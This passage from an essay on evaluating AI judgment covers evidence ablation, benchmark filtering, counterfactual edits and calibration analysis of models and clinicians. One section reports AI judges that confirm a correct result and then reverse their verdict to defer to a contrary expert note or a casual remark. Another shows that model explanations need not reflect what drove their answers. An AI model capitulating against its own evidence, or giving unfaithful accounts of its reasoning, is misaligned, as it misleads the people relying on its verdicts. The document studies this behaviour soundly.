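| Image only | 77.3% | 47.9% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 50.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so always giving one answer scores 50%. With neither the report nor the image, the model did exactly as well as always answering "yes". Removing only the image lowered accuracy by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.6) but raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 points. The image seems to have made the model more likely to answer "yes", which was the more common answer, without helping it tell the cases apart.

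### Hypotheses without premises

Ablation has a precedent in research on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, paid workers read each premise and wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that the workers' writing habits revealed the answers. For example, they often wrote a contradiction by adding "not".

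In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. The model did better on six of them than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It was right 69% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34% for that baseline and 89% for the best model that read both the premise and the hypothesis.

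A partial-input baseline is a model trained from scratch on the reduced input, so it can find patterns that a finished system never learned. Ablation tests the finished system without retraining it, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same test.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) applied both methods to AI systems that answer questions about images. It tested four leading models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro) on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and often described the missing images in detail. The share they kept ranged from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

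These percentages are accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, a ratio that gives credit for guessing. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that was right 75% of the time with the scans and flipped a coin without them would "keep" 67% of its accuracy. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score expected from guessing:

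corrected share = (accuracy without − chance) ÷ (accuracy with − chance)

With the evidence withheld, one small model kept similar shares of its accuracy on two benchmarks before the correction, 83% and 85%. After the correction, the shares were 27% and 66%.

The Mirage study gives enough detail to do the same for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each:

| Model | Without images | With images | Difference | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
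|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 17.7 points | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 18.6 points | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 36.7 points | 47% | 25% |

All three models did much better than chance without the images, and all three clearly improved with them. The study doesn't report how many questions each model got right only with the images or only without them, but its other totals imply that the margin of error on GPT-5.1's gain is less than five points.

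The last row conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that on every benchmark each model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from them. Gemini-3-Pro gained more from the images than it scored without them, both here and on a set of general medical questions. Asadi and colleagues report these counts in a different part of the study, so the counts may come from a different run.

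Averages also hide large differences between subjects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the Mirage study's framework to test ten kinds of image, from pathology slides to scanned documents. Including the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 point to 77 points.

In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues took a language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model had three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions came from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of its kind. On questions held back from training, the model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers had released the original model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely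 to have memorized the test beforehand.

This case resembles that of the small contract model, which learned from thousands of recorded verdicts. The X-ray model had far more practice on this benchmark's questions than any radiologist could have had, and it must have learned which answers tend to go with which wordings. We can therefore conclude little from the result about how well radiologists read X-rays. But it shows that a system could beat radiologists on ReXVQA without reading any X-rays, so another system's win there is weak evidence that it reads them well.

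### Whether to mention that the image is missing

An evaluator can leave out an image without comment, or tell the model that the image is missing and ask for a best guess. The choice affects the score. Asadi and colleagues compared the two prompts on three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 did worse on all three when it was told to guess. On the benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects and worse in 5 when the image was left out without comment.

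Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as though the image were there draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The evidence for this is thin, because their guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, and a change of wording alone can shift scores by several points. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on a Ukrainian exam for judges, showing them the four answer options without the question. On a sample of 400 items, GPT-5.6 scored 52% with the original prompt, 48% with one that called the task guessing, and 46% with a minimal prompt that didn't mention guessing.

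Whatever the explanation, evaluators should run both prompts and use the higher score as the no-evidence result, because the lower one would exaggerate what the evidence contributes. Refusals also exaggerate it, since a model that declines to answer without the image gets no credit even for questions it could have guessed.

The rest of the prompt matters too. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro was more accurate without images on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, probably because the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training. Their prompts named the benchmark for five of the six benchmarks, so the 70–80% might have been lower with neutral wording. They also gave the OpenAI model a lower reasoning setting without images, because the higher one sometimes caused endless loops, but they report that this made no significant difference where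 they checked.

### Deleting the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, that removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. When they applied it to three benchmarks using GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions.

Of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 240 remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full test to 15.4% on these questions, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options.

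A model that sees an image should not score worse than random guessing, and the filter is the likely cause. It removes questions that were answered by a lucky guess along with those that give away their answers. Three models guessing at random would all miss a five-option question with probability (4/5)³, or 51%, so the filter would delete 49% of the questions even if none contained any clues.

The filtered test keeps only the questions that every model got wrong when guessing without the image. If a model cannot make out an image and falls back on the answer it would have given without it, that answer is right fairly often on the full test but always wrong on the filtered one. Random guesses would still sometimes be right on the filtered test.

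With only 240 questions, a random guesser would score as low as GPT-5.1 did about one time in 20, so that result alone could be bad luck. Ovcharov found the same effect on 8,128 exam items, which were left after deleting those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected by chance.

B-Clean also discards good evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 was wrong without images on 586 of the MicroVQA questions. The filter deleted 346 of these because a Gemini model had guessed the answers correctly. The study's totals imply that GPT-5.1 answered at least 148 of those 346 correctly when given the images.

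Filtering a test against one model does not clean it for others either. GPT-5.6, which Ovcharov did not use to select items, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the questions. Asadi and colleagues similarly say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Filtered scores may not be reliable even for ranking models. Model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after filtering, and Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that guessing had inflated the original rankings. But Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that a similar filter can change rankings by itself. They filtered four language tests against each of 18 models in turn. The rankings depended on which model they had filtered against, and that model's results usually suffered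 most. Human annotators had also disagreed disproportionately often on the questions that remained.

Less strict filters reduce the role of luck. *MMGist* (2026) removed a question only if five models' average accuracy on it without images was above 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 41% of its questions. Such a filter may make sense for building a new test, but someone evaluating a system on an existing test can keep every question and report the paired difference. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between the scores with and without images.

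The difference can be turned into a skill score by using the model's own no-image run as the baseline. On MicroVQA, the images removed 32% of GPT-5.1's errors, 34% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's and 54% of Gemini-3-Pro's. After the filter, the two Gemini models scored 22.1% and 23.2%, which makes them look almost equally good at using images. (If Gemini-3-Pro often declined to answer without images, the 54% is too high. A guessing prompt would help settle that.)

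### Tests that need their evidence

On some tests, scores fall sharply when the evidence is withheld. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) asked ten models the same 98 questions about Mexican financial regulation, on topics such as reporting deadlines and monetary thresholds. The models answered with and without passages of official text, which a search program supplied, up to three per question. They got between 16 and 36 questions right without the passages and between 95 and 98 right with them.

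The smallest gain from adding the passages was 63 points, and no model got a question right without the passages that it got wrong with them. The models had to write their answers, so they couldn't gain points by choosing among options.

The comparison has flaws that make a large difference more likely. Models could decline to answer when they had no passages, but not when they had them. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of allowing models to decline versus requiring an answer on 56 other questions, for which the search had found nothing. Requiring an answer significantly raised the scores of only two of the ten models, by about 11 and 13 points, which is too little to explain a gain of 63 points.

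Hu and colleagues also chose the 98 questions after seeing some of the results. The search had found passages for 135 questions, and AI agents checked whether those passages contained every fact in the reference answer. The agents could see which answers had been marked wrong, and this may have influenced their decisions. AI judges also scored the answers. Two of the models scored 86% on all 135 questions, so the near-perfect scores on the 98 partly reflect which questions Hu and colleagues kept.

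Checking the passages was necessary because about a quarter of the 135 questions came with text that lacked some or all of the facts needed to answer them. Removing a passage that doesn't contain the answer shouldn't lower a model's score, and an evaluator who hadn't checked could mistake the unchanged score for a failure to read.

Eleven models scored from 34% to 89% on the 56 questions without passages, but their scores hardly differed from one another when a passage contained the answer. A leaderboard that combined both kinds of question would therefore mostly rank the models by their prior knowledge of regulation.

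A model can also pass some visual tasks without seeing the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 522 visual reasoning tasks with the images and other media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. A filter that used a single attempt would have marked many of those tasks as flawed because of a lucky pass.

An evaluator can also build a test so that nobody can beat chance without the evidence. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs each question with two images that require opposite answers. A model that sees neither image has no reason to change its answer between them, and if it gives the same answer both times it scores exactly 50%. Three models scored 30 to 36 points higher with the images than without them. A fourth, LLaVA, gained 3.7 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 8.6, so it may have gained nothing.

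### What a high score without evidence leaves open

A high score without the evidence shows only that the test doesn't require the evidence. A system may still use the evidence when it has it, just as a radiologist who could guess the answer from the question would still look at the X-ray. In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. Some readers drew sweeping conclusions from the study. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, wrote that when a model tops an X-ray benchmark without any X-rays, "you know something is deeply wrong". Such a score does show that the benchmark is flawed as a test of reading X-rays.

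After the hypothesis-only results, many language researchers dismissed high scores on datasets such as SNLI as the product of shortcuts. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simple models could answer from shortcuts and rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model trained on the full examples got more than 70% of the rewritten ones right in most categories, so it was clearly using the context, but it got only 42% right in one category. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks, concluded that models sometimes rely on the shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

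Training does little to make a model use an image when the question alone nearly determines the answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that a model that ignores images falls short of the best possible training score only by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. When that amount is small, ignoring the image barely lowers the score. This explains how a model could learn to ignore images, but it doesn't show whether a particular model did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone.

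Models given the same shortcut can differ in how much they rely on it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which AI judges read the log of a failed task and identify the step that went wrong. In one part, the logs recorded the agent's reasoning up to the faulty step and almost never after it, so a judge could be right 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with any reasoning, without understanding the log. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, which left the correct answer unchanged but made the shortcut fail. Judges trained on the benchmark's answers lost 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. The X-ray model trained on ReXVQA is in the same position as the trained judges, while a general-purpose model might be in either group.

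A large drop in score when the evidence is withheld doesn't prove careful reading either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model for SNLI one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. The word was often useless to a human reader. For example, "camera" helped the model decide that a boy was not crying, apparently because people who face the camera in photographs are usually smiling. A chest X-ray could contain a similar clue, such as a marker showing which hospital took it. A system that had learned which hospitals have the sickest patients would lose much of its score without the X-rays, even if it had used only the marker.

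## Change the evidence or the stated odds and see whether the judgment follows

Removing an X-ray shows whether a system could pass the test without it. An evaluator can find out what the system uses when the X-ray is there by altering the X-ray, or the information that comes with it, and seeing how the answer changes. This requires at least two answers about the same case. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) likewise tells graders to score how well a model updates its beliefs only when the case makes a change visible, and to mark the item "not applicable" for a single snapshot.

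### Swap the evidence between cases

Suppose an 80-year-old's chest X-ray shows a shadow and a 25-year-old's is clear. The evaluator swaps the X-rays without changing the referral forms. Suppose also that 20% of the clinic's older patients and 2% of its younger patients have the disease. A shadow has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a clear X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 0.2.

A judge who uses both the X-rays and age should lower the older patient's probability from 83% to 5% and raise the younger patient's from 0.4% to 29%. A judge who uses age alone will give the older patient 20% and the younger patient 2% both times. The evaluator should compare probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, because the younger patient's 29% still counts as a "no".

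Swapping X-rays within one hospital also keeps the marker that shows where they were taken constant, so any change in the answer must come from something else in the image.

Swapping scans between patients can produce cases that contradict themselves. A man's form may be paired with a scan of a womb, or a scan may show a pacemaker in a patient with no history of heart trouble. A careful radiologist would suspect a mix-up and might ignore the scan, and a system that did the same would fail the test for a good reason. Swapping between patients of similar age, sex and medical history avoids most of these problems, and the test still works because a judge who relies on the form would give the same answer after the swap. Long written records are harder to swap because so many of their facts depend on one another.

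### Edit one decisive fact

A smaller intervention is to change one important fact and leave the rest of the case alone. A judge who reads the evidence should change their judgment in the direction the new fact supports, and by more when the change is larger, while one who relies on base rates should hardly change it. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a test of this kind by rewriting contexts in ways that changed the correct answer.

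In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimate intensive-care patients' risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They then edited each patient's record to make the breathing rate, oxygen level and need for extra oxygen worse or better by a small, medium or large amount. Across 4,545 cases, the worse readings raised the average estimate by 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and the better ones lowered it by 12, 19 and 26. When the new information only repeated the old readings, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time, which suggests the model was not simply reacting to being told something new.

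The model's answers clearly depended on the evidence, but they were poor. On the unedited records its AUC was 0.545, barely better than guessing, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The task was hard partly because Zeng and Zhang had matched patients who later needed a ventilator with others of the same sex and similar age in the same type of unit. An edit test can therefore show that a system uses the evidence without showing that it uses it well.

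People handle some edits much better than models do. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited interviews about depression in ways that should change what the interviews support, for example by attributing a symptom to somebody other than the patient or having the patient take back an earlier statement. Human annotators correctly identified what the edited text supported 80–92% of the time, depending on the type of edit. Individual AI judges did so 4–28% of the time, although technical errors accounted for some of their early failures.

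Edited cases can also look artificial. A real patient whose oxygen level fell by seven points would usually show other signs, such as changed blood tests. A model might ignore the isolated reading because it doesn't fit the rest of the record, or give it more weight than it would in a real record because it stands out. Zeng and Zhang warn that their edited cases do not represent the natural course of an illness. Researchers can check for this problem by mixing edited and original records and asking clinicians to pick out the edited ones. If the clinicians can tell them apart, the edits should be made more realistic.

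### Change the stated odds

The evaluator can instead keep the evidence fixed and change the base rate given in the prompt. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, a base rate of 10% gives prior odds of 1:9 and posterior odds of 4:9, or a probability of 31%. A base rate of 50% gives posterior odds of 4:1, or 80%.

| Stated base rate | Judge who combines it with the evidence | Judge who repeats the base rate | Judge who ignores the base rate |
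|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 63% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 80% |

The judge who repeats the base rate moves the most, by 80 points, so a large shift does not prove good judgment. A better check is to divide the posterior odds by the prior odds in each row, which always gives 4 for the judge who combines the base rate with the evidence.

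For most real cases nobody knows the likelihood ratio, but for simple games of chance anyone can calculate it. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) used experiments in which someone secretly picks one of two cages with different mixtures of balls, using a die or something similar, and then draws a few balls from it. Players know the odds of each cage being picked and see the balls drawn. GPT-3.5 often ignored the odds. GPT-4 usually knew that it should use Bayes' rule but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4o did slightly better than the human players, who were more than 96% as successful as a perfect player. Mu and colleagues call the newest models' performance "superhuman", but counting coloured balls takes no skill in reading evidence, so the models' advantage was in combining the count with the odds.

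Zeng and Zhang ran a version of this test on their intensive-care patients. They kept the current medical evidence fixed and told the model that its own previous estimate of the patient's risk had been 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. Of the 4,580 snapshots of patients' records they tested, 4,574 produced usable answers at all five levels. Raising the supplied figure from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points on average. In about 30% of the snapshots, the estimate fell at least once as the supplied figure rose. In a second group of patients, for whom the model estimated the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the average shift was 24.5 points.

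A 26-point shift could be too large or too small, depending on what the supplied figure represents. If it were a true base rate, the shift would be right only if the evidence were very strong, with a likelihood ratio of about 25 in either direction. The model could hardly tell these patients apart, so in that case it should have relied on the base rate much more. But the prompt presented the figure as an earlier assessment, with no reasons attached. Such an assessment would mostly rest on readings the model could still see, and the model should not count them twice. Zeng and Zhang take the second view and treat the shift as a weakness. The model's average error was 59 points when the supplied figure pointed the wrong way, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

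### Contradict the evidence with an expert's opinion

When the evidence is nearly decisive, a supplied opinion should make little difference. Suppose a judge has checked a result and is 99% sure that it is correct, and then learns that a reviewer who is right nine times in ten thinks it is wrong. The odds fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so the judge should still be about 92% sure.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that grade the work of other AI systems. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files before giving a verdict. One judge, for example, confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly. The researchers ran each case three times without a hint, then three times with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. After seeing the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts,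 depending on the judge and the type of task. They also reversed about one in ten correct verdicts after a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work.

Because the note always contradicted the judge, it was helpful whenever the judge had been wrong. After seeing the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 30% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its correct ones. A judge that always followed the note would reverse every verdict, and one that checked it perfectly would reverse only the wrong ones. Sonnet 4.6 usually kept its verdict, but it was not very selective about which ones it reversed. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut reversals of correct verdicts to 5%, but also cut reversals of wrong ones to 12%.

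In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, as classified by a panel of AI models, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then gave the opposite verdict. Both models reversed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more steps, though difficult cases may need more steps and also leave more room for doubt. A diagnostic system might behave similarly if its prompt included the referring doctor's suspicion, so an evaluator should test it with that suspicion changed.

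### Add a fact that should override the usual answer

Another test, based on Meehl's broken-leg example, is to add a rare fact that almost settles the question. The system should abandon its usual answer if it reads the evidence and keep it if it relies on base rates.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Most people and models first estimate that the man is more likely to be the doctor. They are then told that one of the two, in some versions the woman, recently performed surgery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, changed their estimates almost as much as Bayes' rule requires, and so did people in an earlier study.

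The order of the questions mattered, however. When asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, the models nearly always answered 0%, which makes it certain that the person who operated is the doctor. When that question came first, Claude put the probability that this person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 trials. When it came last, Claude's median answer was 95%. Claude had the relevant knowledge in both versions but applied it fully only after stating it. An evaluator should therefore avoid questions that draw attention to the decisive fact, because noticing it is part of what the test measures.

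This example is also easier than a real broken-leg case, because the surgery is the only new fact in the prompt. A harder version would put the surgery in the middle of a long record.

### The starting estimate and the update

Asking for a probability before and after a test result shows whether a judge's advantage comes from its starting estimate or from how it updates on the result. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues did this with 553 primary care clinicians and compared their answers with estimates from published research (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-4, running each one 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 2023). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues then gave them to OpenAI's o1-preview (*Superhuman performance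 of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024).

Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that a judge in effect used. These are the ratios for a positive result, calculated from the median answers:

| Case | Published research | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Ratio used for a positive chest X-ray | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
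| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Ratio used for a positive mammogram | 13–33 | 19 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, before the test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Ratio used for a positive stress test | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |
| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| Ratio used for a positive urine culture | 9 | 16 | 26 | 51 |

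Most of the models' advantage was in the starting estimate. GPT-4 started closer to the research than the clinicians did in three of the four cases, and o1-preview did in all four. But after a positive result GPT-4 updated less accurately than the clinicians every time. o1-preview updated much better than they did on the stress test, worse on the X-ray and the urine culture, and no better on the mammogram. (Morgan and colleagues calculated a ratio for each clinician separately. The medians were 44 for the mammogram and 9 for the urine culture, and about the same as in the table for the other two.)

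The mammogram case shows the advantage most clearly. The patient was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, so the starting estimate was almost purely a base rate. After a positive result, the clinicians estimated her risk at 50% and GPT-4 estimated it at 8%. The research-based range was 3–9%. GPT-4 was much closer even though it gave the mammogram too little weight.

Results were more mixed when the test was negative. Clinicians kept their estimate of breast cancer risk at 5% after a negative mammogram, while both models lowered theirs. After a negative chest X-ray, the models' estimates of 25% and 29% were closer to the research figure than the clinicians' 50%, but only because two errors partly cancelled out. The models' initial estimates were too high, and they then treated the negative result as roughly twice as informative as it is. GPT-4 even raised its estimate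 of heart trouble from 2.5% to 5% after a negative stress test.

GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule when it was given all the numbers. A fifth question described a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. GPT-4 correctly put the probability of disease after a positive result at 2%, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%.

The urine case happened to resemble an override test. The patient had no pain or difficulty urinating, so a positive culture would most likely mean harmless bacteria rather than the infection the question was about. According to Rodman and colleagues, some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answers did not reflect it. The middle half of clinicians' answers ranged from 30% to 95%, while GPT-4's ranged from 90% to 95%.

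Four short cases are too few to show how models and doctors compare in general, and both models are now old. Brodeur and colleagues published the latest version of their study in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, dropping "superhuman" from the title. The study also compares the diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 and two physicians suggested for 76 real emergency patients at three stages of care. When the patients first arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. By admission to a ward, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%.

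o1's lead over the two physicians was widest when there was least information, as we would expect if the lead came mainly from prior knowledge. But o1 started with fewer errors, so it had less room to improve. The later information removed 44% of its errors, compared with 53% and 39% for the physicians, so o1 seems to have used that information about as well as they did. The first stage also included vital signs and a nurse's notes, and o1 may have read those better than the physicians did.

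### Why an explanation is not enough

A system can give a correct answer, with or without a convincing explanation, when the case does not contain enough evidence to support that answer. Asking the system for its reasons would be much easier than changing the evidence or the stated odds, but it is therefore not a reliable test of whether the system read the evidence.

Xu and colleagues had three models decide from interview transcripts whether patients had specific symptoms of depression. They compared the answers with the patients' recorded scores, which could reflect information missing from the transcripts. Each model got 52 of 87 decisions right, and all three were right on the same 42. The transcript contained sufficient evidence for the answer in only 8 of those 42, contained partial evidence or none in 28, and supported the opposite answer in 6. If an interview never mentions sleep,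 for example, a model can still be right that the patient sleeps normally, perhaps because most patients in the data do.

The researchers also told the models to find a decisive quotation from the patient before answering, though this can't supply evidence that the interview lacks. The share of each model's decisions that were correct but unsupported was 48–49% without this instruction and 47–54% with it.

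This audit does not show that the models relied on base rates, and Xu and colleagues say they make no claim about how the models reached their answers. Across the whole benchmark, 83% of decisions lacked sufficient evidence, about the same share as among the 42. A model could also reasonably combine partial evidence with a base rate. AI judges rated the evidence, and similar judges had done badly on the edited interviews. But replacing their ratings with human ones lowered the average share of correct answers that lacked support only from 82% to 79%.

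Training can also change a model's explanations without changing its answers. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for explanations that covered more of the evidence, as well as for correct answers. In one example, a model answered the same question correctly at three points in training, but its explanation covered none of the three relevant details at first, then two, then all three. This training also raised accuracy on new tasks by 2.7 points more than rewarding correct answers alone did, so the explanations probably had some effect on the answers. Still, an evaluator who saw only the last explanation could not tell whether the model needed those details to find the answer.

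A system's explanation is more useful if the evaluator treats it as a prediction and tests it. Suppose the system's output attributes a patient's likely need for a ventilator to a fast breathing rate. The evaluator can change the rate to normal and run the case again. If the estimate stays the same and nothing else in the record supports it, the breathing rate was not the reason.

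## Separate calibration from discrimination in the scores

Changing the evidence shows whether a system's answers depend on it, but not how much of the system's lead over human experts comes from reading the evidence. Some of the lead may come from better calibration rather than better discrimination. If the system and the experts both gave probabilities, an evaluator can use the answers already collected to measure calibration and discrimination separately.

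### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the account of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The first step is to group the cases by the probability the judge gave them. Suppose every case in a group got the probability p, and a share o of them turned out positive. The group's average Brier score is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

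The first term on the right is the squared gap between what the judge stated and what happened. The second is the error that would remain if the judge had stated exactly o.

The next step is to average over all the groups, counting each in proportion to its size. If ō is the base rate for the whole set, then

average of o(1 − o) = ō(1 − ō) − average of (o − ō)²

and the full score is

Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

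The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, so the score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures calibration, and despite the name, lower is better. A perfectly calibrated judge scores zero. Resolution measures discrimination. It is zero if positive cases are equally common in every group, and it grows as the judge sorts cases into groups with more extreme rates. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every judge who takes the test. It is also the Brier score of someone who states the base rate for every case, so a judge beats the base rate only if their resolution is larger than their reliability.

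### An expert who loses to a constant

Suppose 20 of 100 cases are positive, and a model gives every case a probability of 20%. An expert sorts the cases into a group of 40, of which 16 are positive, and a group of 60, of which 4 are positive. The expert gives the first group 70% and the second 30%, but the true rates are 40% and 6.7%. For the expert,

reliability = 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.40)² + 0.6 × (0.30 − 0.067)² = 0.069

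resolution = 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.20)² + 0.6 × (0.067 − 0.20)² = 0.027

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 20% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Expert, 70% and 30% | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| Same expert, recalibrated to 40% and 6.7% | 0 | 0.027 | 0.160 | 0.133 |

The model wins by a wide margin without using any information about individual cases. The expert put 80% of the positive cases in the first group and only 30% of the negative ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. But the expert's probabilities were too high for both groups, which hurt the expert's score more than the sorting helped it. With the two probabilities corrected, the expert beats the model.

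### Recalibrate both sides before comparing them

A common way to make this correction is Platt scaling, which adjusts a judge's probabilities with two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of new probability = a × log-odds of stated probability + b

For the expert in the example, a = 1.32 and b = −1.52 turn 70% into 40% and 30% into 6.7%. As long as a is positive, the correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot improve how well a judge ranks them.

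The evaluator should estimate a and b on one set of cases and apply them to another, for the same reason that Meehl wanted formulas tested on new patients. One way is to split the cases into halves and use each half to correct the other. Igoe and colleagues did this in their October 2026 study of biological hypotheses, half of which were true. Their main results table includes a row for a constant forecast of 50%, so readers can see at once which models did better than ignoring the evidence:

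| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Classifier trained on this task | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.171 |

After recalibration, the two general-purpose models score far better than the constant forecast. Recalibration also cuts the trained classifier's lead over Opus 5 from 0.100 to 0.029, so about 70% of the original lead came from better calibration.

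Correcting only one side would bias the comparison. Igoe and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol's calibration error was 0.024 after correction, compared with 0.066 for the uncorrected classifier. But when they corrected the classifier too, its error fell to 0.021. Human judges' scores need the same correction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who apply Platt scaling to their own forecasting system in *AIA Forecaster*, say that a fair comparison arguably requires correcting the human forecasts too.

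The cases used to fit the correction should also resemble the test cases. On one set of forecasting questions, Alur and colleagues' uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Platt scaling fitted to other questions from the same set lowered it to 0.1071, while scaling fitted to a different set lowered it only to 0.1104.

After recalibrating both sides, the evaluator can compare their resolution. The comparison should use the same cases for both and include a margin of error, which the evaluator can estimate by repeatedly resampling those cases.

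### Test whether each forecast adds information

A system and an expert can have the same resolution and still notice different things. To find out, the evaluator can predict the outcomes from both forecasts at once:

log-odds of outcome = c + h × log-odds from human + m × log-odds from model

If m is clearly above zero, the model's forecast adds information to the human's, and if h is clearly above zero, the human's adds information to the model's. The evaluator can add each subgroup's base rate as a third variable, so that neither forecast gets credit for differences in base rates between clinics. As with recalibration, the real test is whether the combined forecast does better on new cases.

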